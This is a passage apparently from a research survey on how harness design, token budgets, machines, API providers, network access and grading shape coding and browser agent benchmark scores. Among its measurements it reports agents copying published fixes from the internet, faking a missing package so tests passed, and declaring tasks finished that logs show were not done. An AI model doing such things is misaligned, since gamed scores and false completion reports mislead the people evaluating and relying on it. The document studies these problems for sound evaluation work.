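The small-window result holds fairly well in other tests. The same settings raised the number of solutions from 22 to 53 with Devstral, from 32 to 54 with Qwen3.8 and from 16 to 25 with Nemotron, although the Nemotron gain could be due to chance. On 316 SWE-Bench Pro tasks in a 49,152-token window, they raised the number from 31 to 72 with Qwen3.6. The evidence is weaker when Lewis treats each code repository, rather than each task, as the unit of analysis. On that test, the increase on SWE-Bench Pro remains significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but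 the increase on SWE-bench Verified does not.

Lewis turned on all three modifications together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The results from Fan and colleagues suggest that shortening could account for most of the gain. Their harness kept its own stall detection on throughout, and replacing old outputs with stubs still raised scores by 11 to 52 points in a 32,000-token window. Nobody has measured the effect of stall detection separately.

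### The same operations as tools or as commands

Harnesses can also differ in how they offer the same operation. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside software, a harness presents each operation to the model as a tool with a name, a description and typed arguments. A harness could instead offer the operation as a shell command. *MCP vs. CLI* (Hou, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026), a Scale AI study, compared the two on 50 long office tasks. The researchers generated each command from the definition of the matching MCP tool, so both versions performed the same operations on the same servers. Each model attempted each task at least four times per version, and another model graded the results against a human-written checklist.

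With Claude Opus 4.6, whether commands or MCP worked better depended on the environment. In an environment with over 30,000 records, where tasks required wide searches, the model solved 17.7% of tasks with commands and 8.5% with MCP. In an environment with about 2,000 records and more targeted tasks, it solved 7.3% with commands and 11.8% with MCP. Hou and colleagues give no margins of error. If each environment had half of the tasks, the 9.2-point lead for commands is suggestive, but the 4.5-point lead for MCP could easily be chance.

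Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 performed about equally well with either version. Hou and colleagues attribute this to newer models making fewer mistakes in choosing tools and writing queries. Reasoning had a similar effect on GPT-5.4. With reasoning off, its query error rate was 36% with MCP and 23% with commands. With reasoning on, its rate with MCP was already down to 16%. Easy tasks can't explain why Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did equally well with both versions, because the costs per run and per solved task imply that they solved only about 14% to 16% of the tasks.

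A component's effect on cost can depend on the rest of the harness. Both newer models took at least twice as many turns with commands, partly because they had to look up how the commands worked. Using commands raised the cost of a solved task from $18.90 to $25.10 for Opus 4.8 but lowered it from $25.20 to $12.80 for GPT-5.5. Hou and colleagues ran Opus in Claude Code, which saves large MCP results to files, and GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Agents SDK, which resends them at every call and so makes them much more expensive. That would explain the reversal, but to confirm it they would have to run one of the models in both harnesses.

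Models given both commands and MCP almost always chose MCP, so they did not get the advantages of each. A harness maker who wants models to search with commands and make precise edits through MCP has to build that division into the harness.

### Thirty-five releases of Qwen Code

Developers of commercial harnesses change components all the time. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether these changes together improve the agent. They ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding harness, twice each on the same 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They hosted the model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, on their own server so that it could not change between releases.

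The releases solved between 23% and 39% of the tasks, with no significant upward trend, and one of the earliest had the highest score. Average token use per task rose from 391,000 in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest.

Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute the changes in score to changes in the harness, because the two runs of each release agreed on 87.7% of the task results. But with only 50 tasks, disagreement on the other 12.3% gives the average of two runs a standard error of about 2.5 points, so 35 identical releases would typically span 10 or 11 points by chance. The actual span was 16 points, which suggests that some releases were better than others, but not which ones. Version 0.5.1, for instance, scored 7 points higher than the release before it, and the researchers suggest that a five-line change to the sampling settings may have helped. But chance alone could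 explain the increase, since the largest of 34 steps between identical releases would also be about 7 points.

The jumps in token use are easier to trace. Version 0.1.5 came out a day after 0.1.4 and solved the same share of tasks but used 52% more tokens. The release included a rewrite of the search tools and a new format for tool outputs. The project's automated tests all passed because they check whether the code works, not how the agent behaves.

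Over the whole period, the opening prompt grew by about 8% and the number of turns by 18%. Because the harness resends the history at every turn, these two changes would raise token use by 27% to 39%, about half the actual increase. Longer tool outputs may explain some of the rest.

### How components can matter while complete harnesses tie

In most of these experiments, a component helped when it prevented a failure the model would otherwise have had. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, by Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), offers more direct evidence. An automated process read the logs of failed runs and edited a minimal harness to prevent the same failures, separately for eight programming languages and three models. On new tasks, the gains came mainly from stopping avoidable mistakes, such as submitting code that did not compile or editing a test file that the benchmark later needed to replace.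 In Python, where the models seldom made these mistakes, the edited harnesses improved results very little. They also did little for GPT-5-mini in any language. This may be because GPT-5-mini also made few such mistakes, or because it had to write its own harness edits and wrote them poorly.

If components prevent failures, the near-ties Liu and Han found between complete harnesses are less surprising. An ablation compares a harness with and without a component, while most complete harnesses have some version of the components that matter most. One harness may shorten old results and another may summarise them, but Fan and colleagues found little difference between the two methods when the context window was large. Even mini-SWE-agent, which does neither, loses little if its runs fit in the window.

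The effects of components can also cancel out. With the 550B Nemotron model and a 128,000-token window, context management added 6.0 points on SWE-bench Verified, while planning took away 2.0 and the separate tools 3.6. If these effects are additive, a harness with all three would beat a bare one by 0.4 points, which would look like a tie. Fan and colleagues did not run the bare version, so the sum is only an illustration. The same sum for Mistral gives the full harness a lead of 24 points, nearly all of it from the separate tools.

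## Budgets, machines, network access and grading as confounds

Experimenters who swap harnesses often change other conditions without meaning to. The new harness may use more tokens, run on a larger machine, call the model through a different interface or allow internet access. Each of these can change a score by as much as a typical harness swap does, and a table of pass rates doesn't show which one caused the difference.

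### Token budgets and step limits

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how the token budget affects scores while keeping the harness fixed (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). The researchers ran six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro. Each model attempted each task ten times in one simple harness. In five of the attempts, but not the other five, the model learned after each submission whether it was correct. An attempt could use up to 10 million tokens on Terminal-Bench and 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. The researchers recorded when each attempt first reached a correct answer, so they could also calculate the score at every smaller budget.

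AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this work, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Most of the gain comes well before the upper limit. The largest budgets in published Terminal-Bench evaluations are equivalent to about 7.3 million tokens, and raising the budget from there to 10 million added only 1.3 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, raising it from 16 million to 30 million added 0.3 points.

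Some of the 25% may come from the scoring, which gives credit if any submission in an attempt is correct. Allowing more than one submission raised scores by 10.4 points on Terminal-Bench and 14.4 on SWE-Bench Pro. The main leaderboards for both benchmarks accept only one submission per attempt.

The token budget also changes the gaps between models, because newer models generally gain more from extra tokens. AISI estimates how long a cybersecurity task, measured in human working time, a model can complete 80% of the time. For models released over the past year, the upward trend in this length is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. The pattern is weaker on some software tasks. McFadyen and colleagues compared model generations on six benchmarks, and the share of tasks that newer models could solve increased least on SWE-Bench Pro.

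A tight budget can create a gap between harnesses that otherwise tie. In one run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Liu and Han found that Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode each solved about 83%. They then rescored the same attempts, counting any that produced more than about 7,900 output tokens as failures. Claude Code's score fell to 53.5%, OpenCode's to 49.2% and mini-SWE-agent's to 33.7%. The harnesses that typically produced less output per attempt lost fewer points. An agent that knew about the limit might have used fewer tokens, so a real cap could have had a smaller effect.

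Many evaluators cap the number of steps instead, but equal step limits are not equal budgets. The harness resends the conversation at every step, so if the first prompt has P tokens and each step adds g more, the total input over n steps is roughly:

nP + gn(n − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. The table applies the formula to Liu and Han's measurements with GLM-5.3-Flash, ignoring any shortening of the history.

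| Harness | First prompt (tokens) | Added per step (tokens) | Input over 50 steps | Input over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 17,134 | 937 | 2.0 million | 6.4 million |
| OpenCode | 7,579 | 681 | 1.2 million | 4.1 million |
| mini-SWE-agent | 1,382 | 648 | 0.9 million | 3.3 million |

With the same limit of 100 steps, Claude Code could use almost twice as many tokens as mini-SWE-agent. Step limits in published SWE-Bench Pro evaluations range from 50 to 250, a fivefold difference, but McFadyen and colleagues estimate that these limits correspond to between 473,000 and 16 million tokens, a 34-fold difference. Harnesses also count steps differently. Claude Code's limit covers only the main conversation, so calls by its subagents don't count toward it, and some browser harnesses allow several actions per step.

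How much an agent can do within a time limit depends on how fast the model's server responds, and the limit's effect on scores varies widely. In one of Liu and Han's comparisons, Claude Code had ten hours per task and OpenCode only 96 minutes. Rerunning OpenCode with ten hours removed all 12 timeouts but raised the number of solved attempts only from 31 to 32 of 89. By contrast, Buchanan and colleagues traced a gap of up to 29.9 points between Codex and Terminus 2 to the budget per task.

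Readers often can't tell what limits an agent ran under. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources of benchmark scores and found that 69% reported no token budget, 77% no time limit and 93% no step limit.

### Memory and processors

Coding agents install packages, compile programs and run tests, so their success depends partly on the machine. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) compared six resource settings on Terminal-Bench 2.0, using the same Claude model and harness throughout. The strictest setting limited each task to the benchmark's recommended memory and processor allowance, and the most generous had no cap. The model's success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than under the strictest setting (p < 0.01). Only one of the six gaps between a native harness and Terminus 2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 was larger.

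Each task runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and resource limits. The software that manages containers guarantees each one a set amount of memory and kills any that reaches its memory limit. Anthropic's cluster originally set the guarantee and the limit to the same value, so a momentary spike in memory use could end a run that was going well. Infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of runs under the strictest setting, 2.1% with three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no cap.

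Tripling the recommended resources prevented most of the crashes but barely changed the score (p = 0.40), because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the cap then raised the score by almost 4 points, while errors fell by only 1.6 points. More than half of the gain must therefore have come from runs that would not have crashed under the tighter limit. With more memory, agents could take approaches that had not worked before.

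One task, for example, asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing the usual Python data-science packages, which exhausts a tight memory limit before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. Anthropic did not vary the harness, but a tight limit would lower scores more with a harness whose prompt or tools encourage the first approach.

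The effect is smaller on tasks that need less memory. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, raising memory to five times the baseline increased the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises benchmark makers to specify, for each task, a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the run is killed. It also advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points until they know the setups match.

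### How the harness reaches the model

Epoch AI tested several open-weight models through different API providers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions that requires no agent. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% with the best providers and below 40% with the worst, according to The Decoder. Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits, returned empty replies or cut replies off before the advertised maximum length. These problems affected newer models more than established ones.

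Epoch retried failed requests up to three times and then counted the answer as wrong. It does not do this for its published scores, so the 40-point range shows what can happen when an evaluator doesn't catch the faults. These faults may affect agents more because agents call the model many times per task. If 0.5% of calls failed and the harness never retried, a third of 80-step runs would end early.

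The harness also determines which API is used to call the model. Many harnesses use OpenAI's Chat Completions format because nearly every provider supports it, but some models do worse through it. According to Epoch, OpenAI reported a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer Responses API, and MiniMax reported a 23-point gain on TAU-bench from using its own API. A native harness probably uses the API that best suits its developer's models, which could explain part of its lead over a common harness.

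Claude Code uses Anthropic's format, so Liu and Han had to connect it to other developers' models through a compatibility layer. To check whether the layer held Claude Code back, they ran Claude Opus 5.5 through Anthropic's own interface in all three harnesses. Claude Code's results were close to those of the other two, so the layer was unlikely to be hiding a large advantage.

A setting sent by the harness can also fail to reach the model. Epoch found that an intermediary did not pass its reasoning setting on to Amazon Bedrock, so OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels. A fault like this could affect some harnesses more than others. When Liu and Han switched off reasoning for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its solve rate on hard tasks fell by 11.1 points in mini-SWE-agent (p = 0.04). The rate rose slightly in Claude Code and OpenCode, by margins that could easily be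 chance.

The same limit on reply length can affect harnesses differently. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, replies reached the limit in 52 of Claude Code's runs and 38 of OpenCode's, but only OpenCode, which does not prompt the model to continue, lost tasks as a result.

### Access to published solutions

Many coding benchmarks use bugs that developers have already fixed in public, so an agent with internet access can look up the fix. Whether it has access often depends on the harness. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) reports that SWE-bench leaves network policy to the agent's software, and that none of the benchmarks it surveyed blocks access at the network level. CAIS warns that agents in Bash-based harnesses such as mini-SWE-agent and Terminus 2 can search the internet or the repository's history for the fix unless the evaluator adds safeguards.

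In Liu and Han's early runs, which had internet access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts (71%). Of those 312 attempts, 96% passed, compared with 71% of the attempts that never used the network. Claude models fetched the fix in 4 of 445 attempts. Liu and Han discarded all pass rates from runs with internet access.

Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied published solutions on 351 of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. In an earlier version of *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark of software documentation, 31% of runs retrieved the original change, and another 6% copied from earlier agents' work because the agents shared a machine.

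In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain, at the coding-tool company Cursor, compared agents' scores before and after removing the repository's history and blocking the internet except for package downloads. On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 from 74.7% to 54.0%, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), a benchmark of game-programming tasks, four of the five configurations tested with an open network retrieved published source code, and all four scored higher than they did without network access.

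Removing network access can also change how models rank. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a version of SWE-bench with more programming languages, Composer 2.5 scored 2.8 points above Opus 4.6 with access and 4.5 points below it without.

A model that copies a fix may still be able to solve the task. Jain found that 63% of Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-Bench Pro, or about 55 points of its score, relied on retrieved fixes. Closing access lowered its score by only 14 points, so it could probably have solved about three-quarters of those tasks without the fix. In Dan and colleagues' check, about two-thirds of the copied successes remained successes. Some of the drop may also come from losing legitimate help, such as online documentation.

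Blocking the container's network does not always keep an agent offline, because some harnesses run their web tools outside the container. Dan and colleagues therefore switched these tools off separately. A block can also put a harness at a disadvantage. OpenCode downloads its search program when it first needs it, so its search tools fail offline unless the experimenter installs the program in advance. Experimenters also need to control repository history, since Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8 points in Claw-SWE-Bench when Zheng and colleagues deleted later commits. Epoch AI allows no network access in its SWE-bench Verified runs and removes all history after the date of the original bug report.

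### Faults in grading

The original SWE-Bench Pro graded each solution in the container where the agent had just worked, so anything else the agent had changed there could affect the result. In a few runs without network access, agents could not download a software package and made a fake one instead. Dan and colleagues report that these runs passed in the agent's own container but failed when the tests were run in a fresh copy of the environment with only the agent's code changes applied.

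Grading in the agent's container can also fail good work, and the harness can be the direct cause. When Dan and colleagues compared mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode, they graded each run in the container the agent had used. Pi and OpenCode gave the agent a different version of Node, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, from the one the verifier used. In 13 trials, seven with Pi and six with OpenCode, the agent rebuilt a component with its own version of Node, and the verifier then crashed and the trial counted as a failure.

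This fault affected a tiny share of the trials, but even a few crashes matter when scores are close. Kimi K3 solved ten fewer tasks in Pi than in mini-SWE-agent, and five of its Pi trials had this fault, so it may account for up to half of the gap. A fresh container would probably have prevented the crashes, because the submitted code does not normally include a rebuilt component.

The old verifier also could not add its own tests if the agent had changed the same test data file, so it failed the run. In one task, every correct solution had to change such a file. This fault caused 44 failed runs across Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3, and the repaired verifier had no such failures.

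Faults in the tasks are more common. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the original SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken. A task that rejects correct solutions from every harness hides differences between harnesses. If 30% of the tasks were impossible to pass, a 5-point difference on the rest would appear as 3.5 points overall. Many web benchmarks use a model as the judge, which introduces other errors.

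### Effects and controls

The measurements below come from different models and benchmarks, so their sizes are only a rough guide to which conditions matter most.

| Condition | Measured effect | How to hold it constant |
|---|---|---|
| Token budget | About 25% better performance on software tasks with 10 million tokens than with 1 million | Give every harness the same limit, high enough that few runs reach it, and report tokens used |
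| Step limit | 50 to 250 steps correspond to 473,000 to 16 million tokens | Limit tokens instead, or set the cap so high that it rarely ends a run |
| Time limit | From no detectable effect to a gap of up to 29.9 points | Use the same limit and server, and apply one scoring rule to unfinished runs |
| Memory and processors | 6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 1.5 on SWE-bench | Use identical machines, with a kill limit well above the guaranteed memory |
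| API provider | From about 80% to below 40% for GLM-4.6 on GPQA-Diamond | Use one provider per model, and rerun attempts that fail because of provider errors |
| Model interface | Up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified and 23 points on TAU-bench, by developers' own figures | Use the developer's recommended interface in every harness, and check that settings reach the model |
| Cap on reply length | 86 of 146 attempts solved with a cap of 32,000 tokens and 99 with 131,000, on affected tasks (p = 0.076) | Set the same high cap, and record how each harness handles a cut-off reply |
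| Network and repository history | From under 1 point to 20.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro | Allow access only to the model, switch off web tools that run elsewhere, and remove later history |
| Grading environment | 13 trials lost to a software mismatch and 44 to a verifier fault | Grade only the agent's code changes, in a fresh container |

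## Experiments on browser agents: page structure, screenshots and frameworks

Changing only the observation and action space of a browser harness can move a model's score by more than 30 points.

### Three views of the same page

ComponentBench, the benchmark by Guan and colleagues, has 2,910 short tasks, 30 for each of 97 kinds of control, such as date pickers, sliders and filterable tables. A person typically needs two actions per task. A program in each page checks the state of the control, and the run ends in success as soon as that state is right, so the agent never has to judge whether it has finished. Six general-purpose models attempted every task in four conditions, with a limit of 20 steps:

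| Model | Accessibility tree | Set-of-Marks | Pixels | browser-use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6% | 87.1% | 85.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5% | 77.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.7% | 73.5% | 63.3% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.1% | 78.5% | 48.9% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1% | 74.7% | 77.1% | 85.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.0% | 54.4% | 50.5% | 78.8% |

In the harness shared by the first three conditions, GPT-5 mini solves 83.1% of the tasks with the accessibility tree but only 48.9% when it has to give coordinates. With numbered labels on the screenshot, it solves 78.5%. It can therefore usually pick out the right control in an image, and most of the drop in the coordinate condition probably comes from estimating positions.

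GPT-5.4 scores highest with pixels, 6.8 points above its score with Set-of-Marks (95% interval 5.3 to 8.3) and 2.3 points above its score with the accessibility tree. The second difference is less certain, but its standard error would be only about 0.9 points even if a quarter of the results differed between the two conditions. Since the accessibility-tree condition also includes the screenshot, missing information can't explain the lower score. Either the extra text distracts the model or selecting a control by name works less well for it than pointing to one.

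The advantage of pixels also depends on how cluttered the page is. GPT-5.4 scores 86.1% with pixels and 81.6% with the tree on uncluttered pages, but 72.6% with pixels and 82.3% with the tree on moderately cluttered ones. About 60% of ComponentBench's tasks have no clutter. If a third of the tasks had moderate clutter and the rest had none, pixels and the tree would score about the same overall.

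Random variation between runs is small by comparison. Guan and colleagues ran four of the models twice on 278 tasks, with pixels and with browser-use, and no pass rate changed by more than 1.4 percentage points. Results on individual tasks were less stable. GPT-5 mini with pixels scored 52.5% both times, but 17.3% of its results changed between pass and fail.

The pixel scores may understate what the GPT models can do in a native harness. Guan and colleagues called these models through OpenAI's general chat interface, not its computer-use interface, and their harness's screenshots don't show the mouse cursor.

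### Why browser-use is not a fourth condition

Every model scores highest with browser-use, 1.8 to 9.7 points above its next-best condition. But browser-use is a separate harness that allows four actions per step, so an agent can take up to 80 actions, compared with 20 in the other conditions. A person can complete 97.8% of the tasks in ten actions or fewer, but the extra actions matter more for an agent that needs several attempts to set a date. Running browser-use with one action per step would show how much of its lead comes from the higher action limit.

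Browser-use loses its lead on tasks that require dragging, such as moving a card between columns on a planning board. The table gives average pass rates for the six models on some families of controls:

| Family | Accessibility tree | Set-of-Marks | Pixels | browser-use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragging and resizing | 72.1% | 31.8% | 57.4% | 29.7% |
| Sliders and other precise inputs | 53.8% | 53.9% | 56.2% | 74.0% |
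| Text and code editors | 67.8% | 49.7% | 46.4% | 83.6% |
| Dates and times | 76.2% | 65.8% | 59.4% | 83.4% |
| Buttons, links and menus | 96.1% | 89.9% | 83.1% | 97.3% |

Guan and colleagues explain that browser-use acts on elements in the page's code and can't reproduce a real drag. An agent that works with coordinates can press the mouse button at one point and release it at another. The accessibility-tree condition also names elements and has the highest score, so naming elements is not an obstacle in itself. Set-of-Marks does poorly, perhaps because some places where an item can be dropped have no label.

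Only 120 of the 2,910 tasks are in the dragging family, so this weakness hardly affects browser-use's overall score. But on a project-management site built around movable cards, it could easily determine which harness works better.

Dragging can also fail when it requires very fine control. In one task, GPT-5.4 mini had to drag a meter to 42%. It found the right meter at the first step, but the bar was only about 100 pixels wide, so a one-pixel error changed the value by about one percentage point. The agent overshot and undershot until it ran out of steps, with the meter at about 28%. Guan and colleagues classified 8,864 failed runs, and in a fifth of them the agent found the right control but couldn't set the value.

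### WebPageBench and its event log

*WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) compared complete harnesses on longer tasks. Its six mock Russian-language sites are a marketplace, a bookshop, a grocery service, a rail ticket office, a hotel search and a document archive. When an agent chooses a city or adds an item to the basket, the site logs an event. Each task lists the events that must appear, and the verifier checks that list against the log without using a model as a judge.

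One task is to buy an economy ticket from Moscow to St Petersburg. Its seven conditions cover the two cities, the date, the train, the fare, the basket and the payment. An agent that buys the wrong fare meets six of them but scores zero.

A log can show steps that a check of the final state would miss, but a check of the log can miss later changes. Conditions on quantities use the last matching event, while most others accept any matching event. An agent that selected the economy fare, switched to a more expensive one and then paid might therefore pass.

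The benchmark has 152 tasks. Emelyanov and colleagues wrote 65 of them by hand, and the other 87 repeat some of those with a changed interface, such as a typed date instead of a calendar. They ran each of 24 model–harness pairs once. The table shows the results for three models. "Declared" is the share of tasks that the agent reported as finished, "verified" is the share confirmed from the log, and "both" is the share that were both declared and verified.

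| Model | Harness | Verified | Declared | Both | Steps per task | Cost of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | OpenManus | 82.2% | 100.0% | 82.2% | 7.8 | $17.88 |
| | browser-use | 71.1% | 99.3% | 71.1% | 9.5 | $23.65 |
| | OpenHands | 57.2% | 46.1% | 45.4% | 131.7 | $53.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Ouroboros, fresh memory | 79.6% | 86.8% | 79.6% | 27.8 | $6.69 |
| | browser-use | 70.4% | 99.3% | 70.4% | 10.8 | $3.23 |
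| | Ouroboros, shared memory | 69.7% | 71.7% | 67.8% | 13.1 | $3.91 |
| | OpenHands | 62.5% | 63.8% | 60.5% | 18.1 | $23.19 |
| | OpenManus | 59.2% | 100.0% | 59.2% | 10.8 | $3.04 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | OpenManus | 76.3% | 100.0% | 76.3% | 9.9 | not given |
| | browser-use with Ouroboros prompts | 75.0% | 100.0% | 75.0% | 10.4 | not given |
| | browser-use | 73.7% | 100.0% | 73.7% | 10.8 | not given |
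| | Screenshots only | 48.0% | 49.3% | 37.5% | 17.0 | not given |

The OpenManus entries use OpenManus's prompts on top of browser-use, so both setups operate the browser with the same code and give the model the same kind of view. But Gemini scores 11 points (17 tasks) higher with OpenManus than with plain browser-use, while GPT-5.6 Luna scores 11 points (also 17 tasks) lower.

Each pair ran only once, so the margin of error depends on an assumption about how much results vary between runs. If 20% of results flipped, the standard error would be 3.6 points with 152 independent tasks. But the tasks are not fully independent, because an agent that fails a hotel search will probably also fail several variants of it. With only 65 independent tasks, the standard error would be 5.5 points, half of each 11-point difference. The evidence that the better harness depends on the model is therefore fairly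 good but not conclusive. Qwen's three scores with page structure differ by at most four tasks, which could easily be chance.

Qwen's drop to 48.0% with screenshots is too large to be due to chance. But the screenshot harness also uses a different driver and different prompts, so this comparison, unlike ComponentBench, doesn't isolate the effect of using screenshots. Training for screen use can make up much of the difference. Fara-1.5-9B, a much smaller model built for operating a browser, verifiably solves 63.8% of the tasks from screenshots alone.

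### Tasks declared finished and tasks verified

With OpenManus, GPT-5.6 Luna reported finishing all 152 tasks, but only 90 were confirmed in the log. This 41-point gap is the largest in the study. OpenManus also reported every task as finished with Gemini and Qwen, so its completion reports can't be used to tell whether a particular task succeeded. In OpenHands, the same GPT model reported finishing 63.8% of tasks and verifiably solved 62.5%. Choosing a harness for GPT-5.6 Luna by its completion reports would mean picking OpenManus, which has the lowest verified score of the five harnesses.

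Agents can also fail to declare tasks they have solved. Gemini in OpenHands solved 87 tasks but declared only 69 of those finished. Emelyanov and colleagues count a run that ends in a harness error as not declared, so some of the 18 missing declarations may come from crashes after the agent had solved the task.

### Browser-use and SeeAct on live websites

Mock sites make exact verification possible, but real sites have pop-ups, slow pages and defences against bots. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and a judging model decides whether each run succeeded. For the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues ran it with browser-use and with SeeAct, an agent that analyses screenshots. Their current leaderboard page, *Online Mind2Web*, has one run for each pair:

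| Model | SeeAct | browser-use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 32.0% |
| o3 | 39.0% | 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.3% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26.7% | 29.0% |

The OpenAI models in the table do better with SeeAct and the Claude models with browser-use. If a quarter of the results flipped between runs, the standard error of each difference would be 2.9 points. The 10-point differences for GPT-5, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are more than three times that, but the differences for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini could be due to chance. All the models date from 2025, and the leaderboard no longer adds new ones.

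Kapoor and colleagues also report a ninefold difference in cost between GPT-5 in SeeAct ($171) and Claude Sonnet 4 in browser-use ($1,577). That comparison changes the model as well as the harness. With the model fixed, browser-use costs 4.3 times as much as SeeAct for GPT-5 and 6.4 times as much for Claude Sonnet 4. Even these ratios are uncertain because some costs on the leaderboard are exactly twice what they should be, according to an October 2026 notice that doesn't identify the affected rows.

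### Web tasks from a terminal

*Webwright*, a Microsoft Research post by Lu, Xu and colleagues, describes a browser agent that works through shell commands. The model writes scripts for Playwright, a library for controlling browsers from code, then runs them and reads the output. One script can open a page, fill in a form and set several filters, so a single step may contain many browser actions. The agent gets a screenshot only when it requests one.

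Webwright's agents often declared success too early, as the agents in WebPageBench did. The harness so accepts a claim of success only after the agent has rerun its final script in a fresh folder, saved logs and screenshots, and passed its own review of the result. The harness also summarises the history every 20 steps.

With a limit of 100 steps, Webwright solves 86.7% of Online-Mind2Web tasks with GPT-5.4 and 84.7% with Claude Opus 4.7. Opus takes fewer steps on average (21.9 versus 26.3) but costs $6.09 per task, compared with $2.37 for GPT-5.4.

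The measured gain from the terminal depends on which screenshot agent is the baseline. *Webwright* uses its own baseline, in which GPT-5.4 predicts coordinates, and reports substantial gains at every level of difficulty. Its successor, *CUAWright* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), instead takes a baseline from another paper, in which GPT-5.4 scores 83.4% from screenshots. Webwright beats that baseline by only 3.3 points, or ten tasks, and both score 76.6% on the hard tasks.

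CUAWright scores 88.1% with GPT-5.4, 4.7 points above the screenshot baseline. The gain amounts to 14 tasks, only about twice the standard error if 15% of results flip between success and failure. Most of the gain comes from the hard tasks, where CUAWright scores 88.8%.

The differences are much larger on Odysseys, a set of 200 long web errands whose instructions average 272 words. With GPT-5.4, a screenshot agent scores 33.5%, Webwright 60.1% and CUAWright 77.5%. Even if half of all results flipped between runs, the standard error would be only 5 points. Webwright and CUAWright both work from a terminal but still differ by 17 points, so the terminal can't fully explain the differences. On errands this long, how a harness stores notes and shortens the history may matter as much as how it operates the browser.

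### Different judges, different scores

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that the model solves 92.8% of Online-Mind2Web using screenshots alone. That is higher than the score of either terminal harness and 9 points above the screenshot baseline in *CUAWright*. OpenAI's harness may be better, or its judge may be more lenient. Müller points out in *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research* that OpenAI did not publish the judge, the harness or the results for each task.

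Müller runs the company Browser Use, which claims 97% for its own commercial agent, as scored by a judge the company built. Müller argues that the benchmark's usual judge, which relies on screenshots, is unsuitable for agents that write code because it treats data extracted by a script as invented. The objection is reasonable, but the company also used its new judge to guide an automated search for better harnesses, and such a search can raise scores without improving the agent's work. Browser Use says that it aligned the judge with human judgements and checked for improvement on data not used in the search.

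Judging models disagree with people fairly often. *The Art of Building Verifiers* compares judges using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports how well two automated judges agree with people on two sets of runs, using kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. WebJudge, the judge from the Online-Mind2Web paper, scores 0.44 and 0.26, while the study's own Universal Verifier scores 0.64 and 0.58. Giving WebJudge a stronger model brings only a modest improvement. If a judge and a person each passed 80% of runs, they would agree on 68% by chance, and a kappa of 0.44 would mean that they agreed on about 82%.

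These errors affect comparisons in two ways. Let p be an agent's true success rate, a the share of correct runs that the judge passes and b the share of failed runs that it passes. Then:

measured score = a × p + b × (1 − p)

If the judge passes a = 95% of correct runs and b = 30% of incorrect ones, an agent that solves 80% of the tasks gets a measured score of 82%. When these rates are the same for two harnesses, the measured difference between them is a − b, or 65%, of the true difference. But a harness that works through code may leave fewer useful screenshots. If the judge therefore passes only 85% of that harness's correct runs, its measured score falls to 74%, 8 points below that of an equally good harness.

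Both terminal harnesses deal with this by telling the agent to save screenshots of important moments. The agent therefore chooses part of the evidence used to grade it, whereas a conventional screenshot agent leaves a record of every step.

Published scores can also have different denominators. Müller writes that many companies remove tasks they consider impossible before they report a score. An agent that solves 255 of the 300 tasks would score 85.0%, or 89.5% if the company removed 15 of the unsolved tasks.

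### When the model is right but the click is wrong

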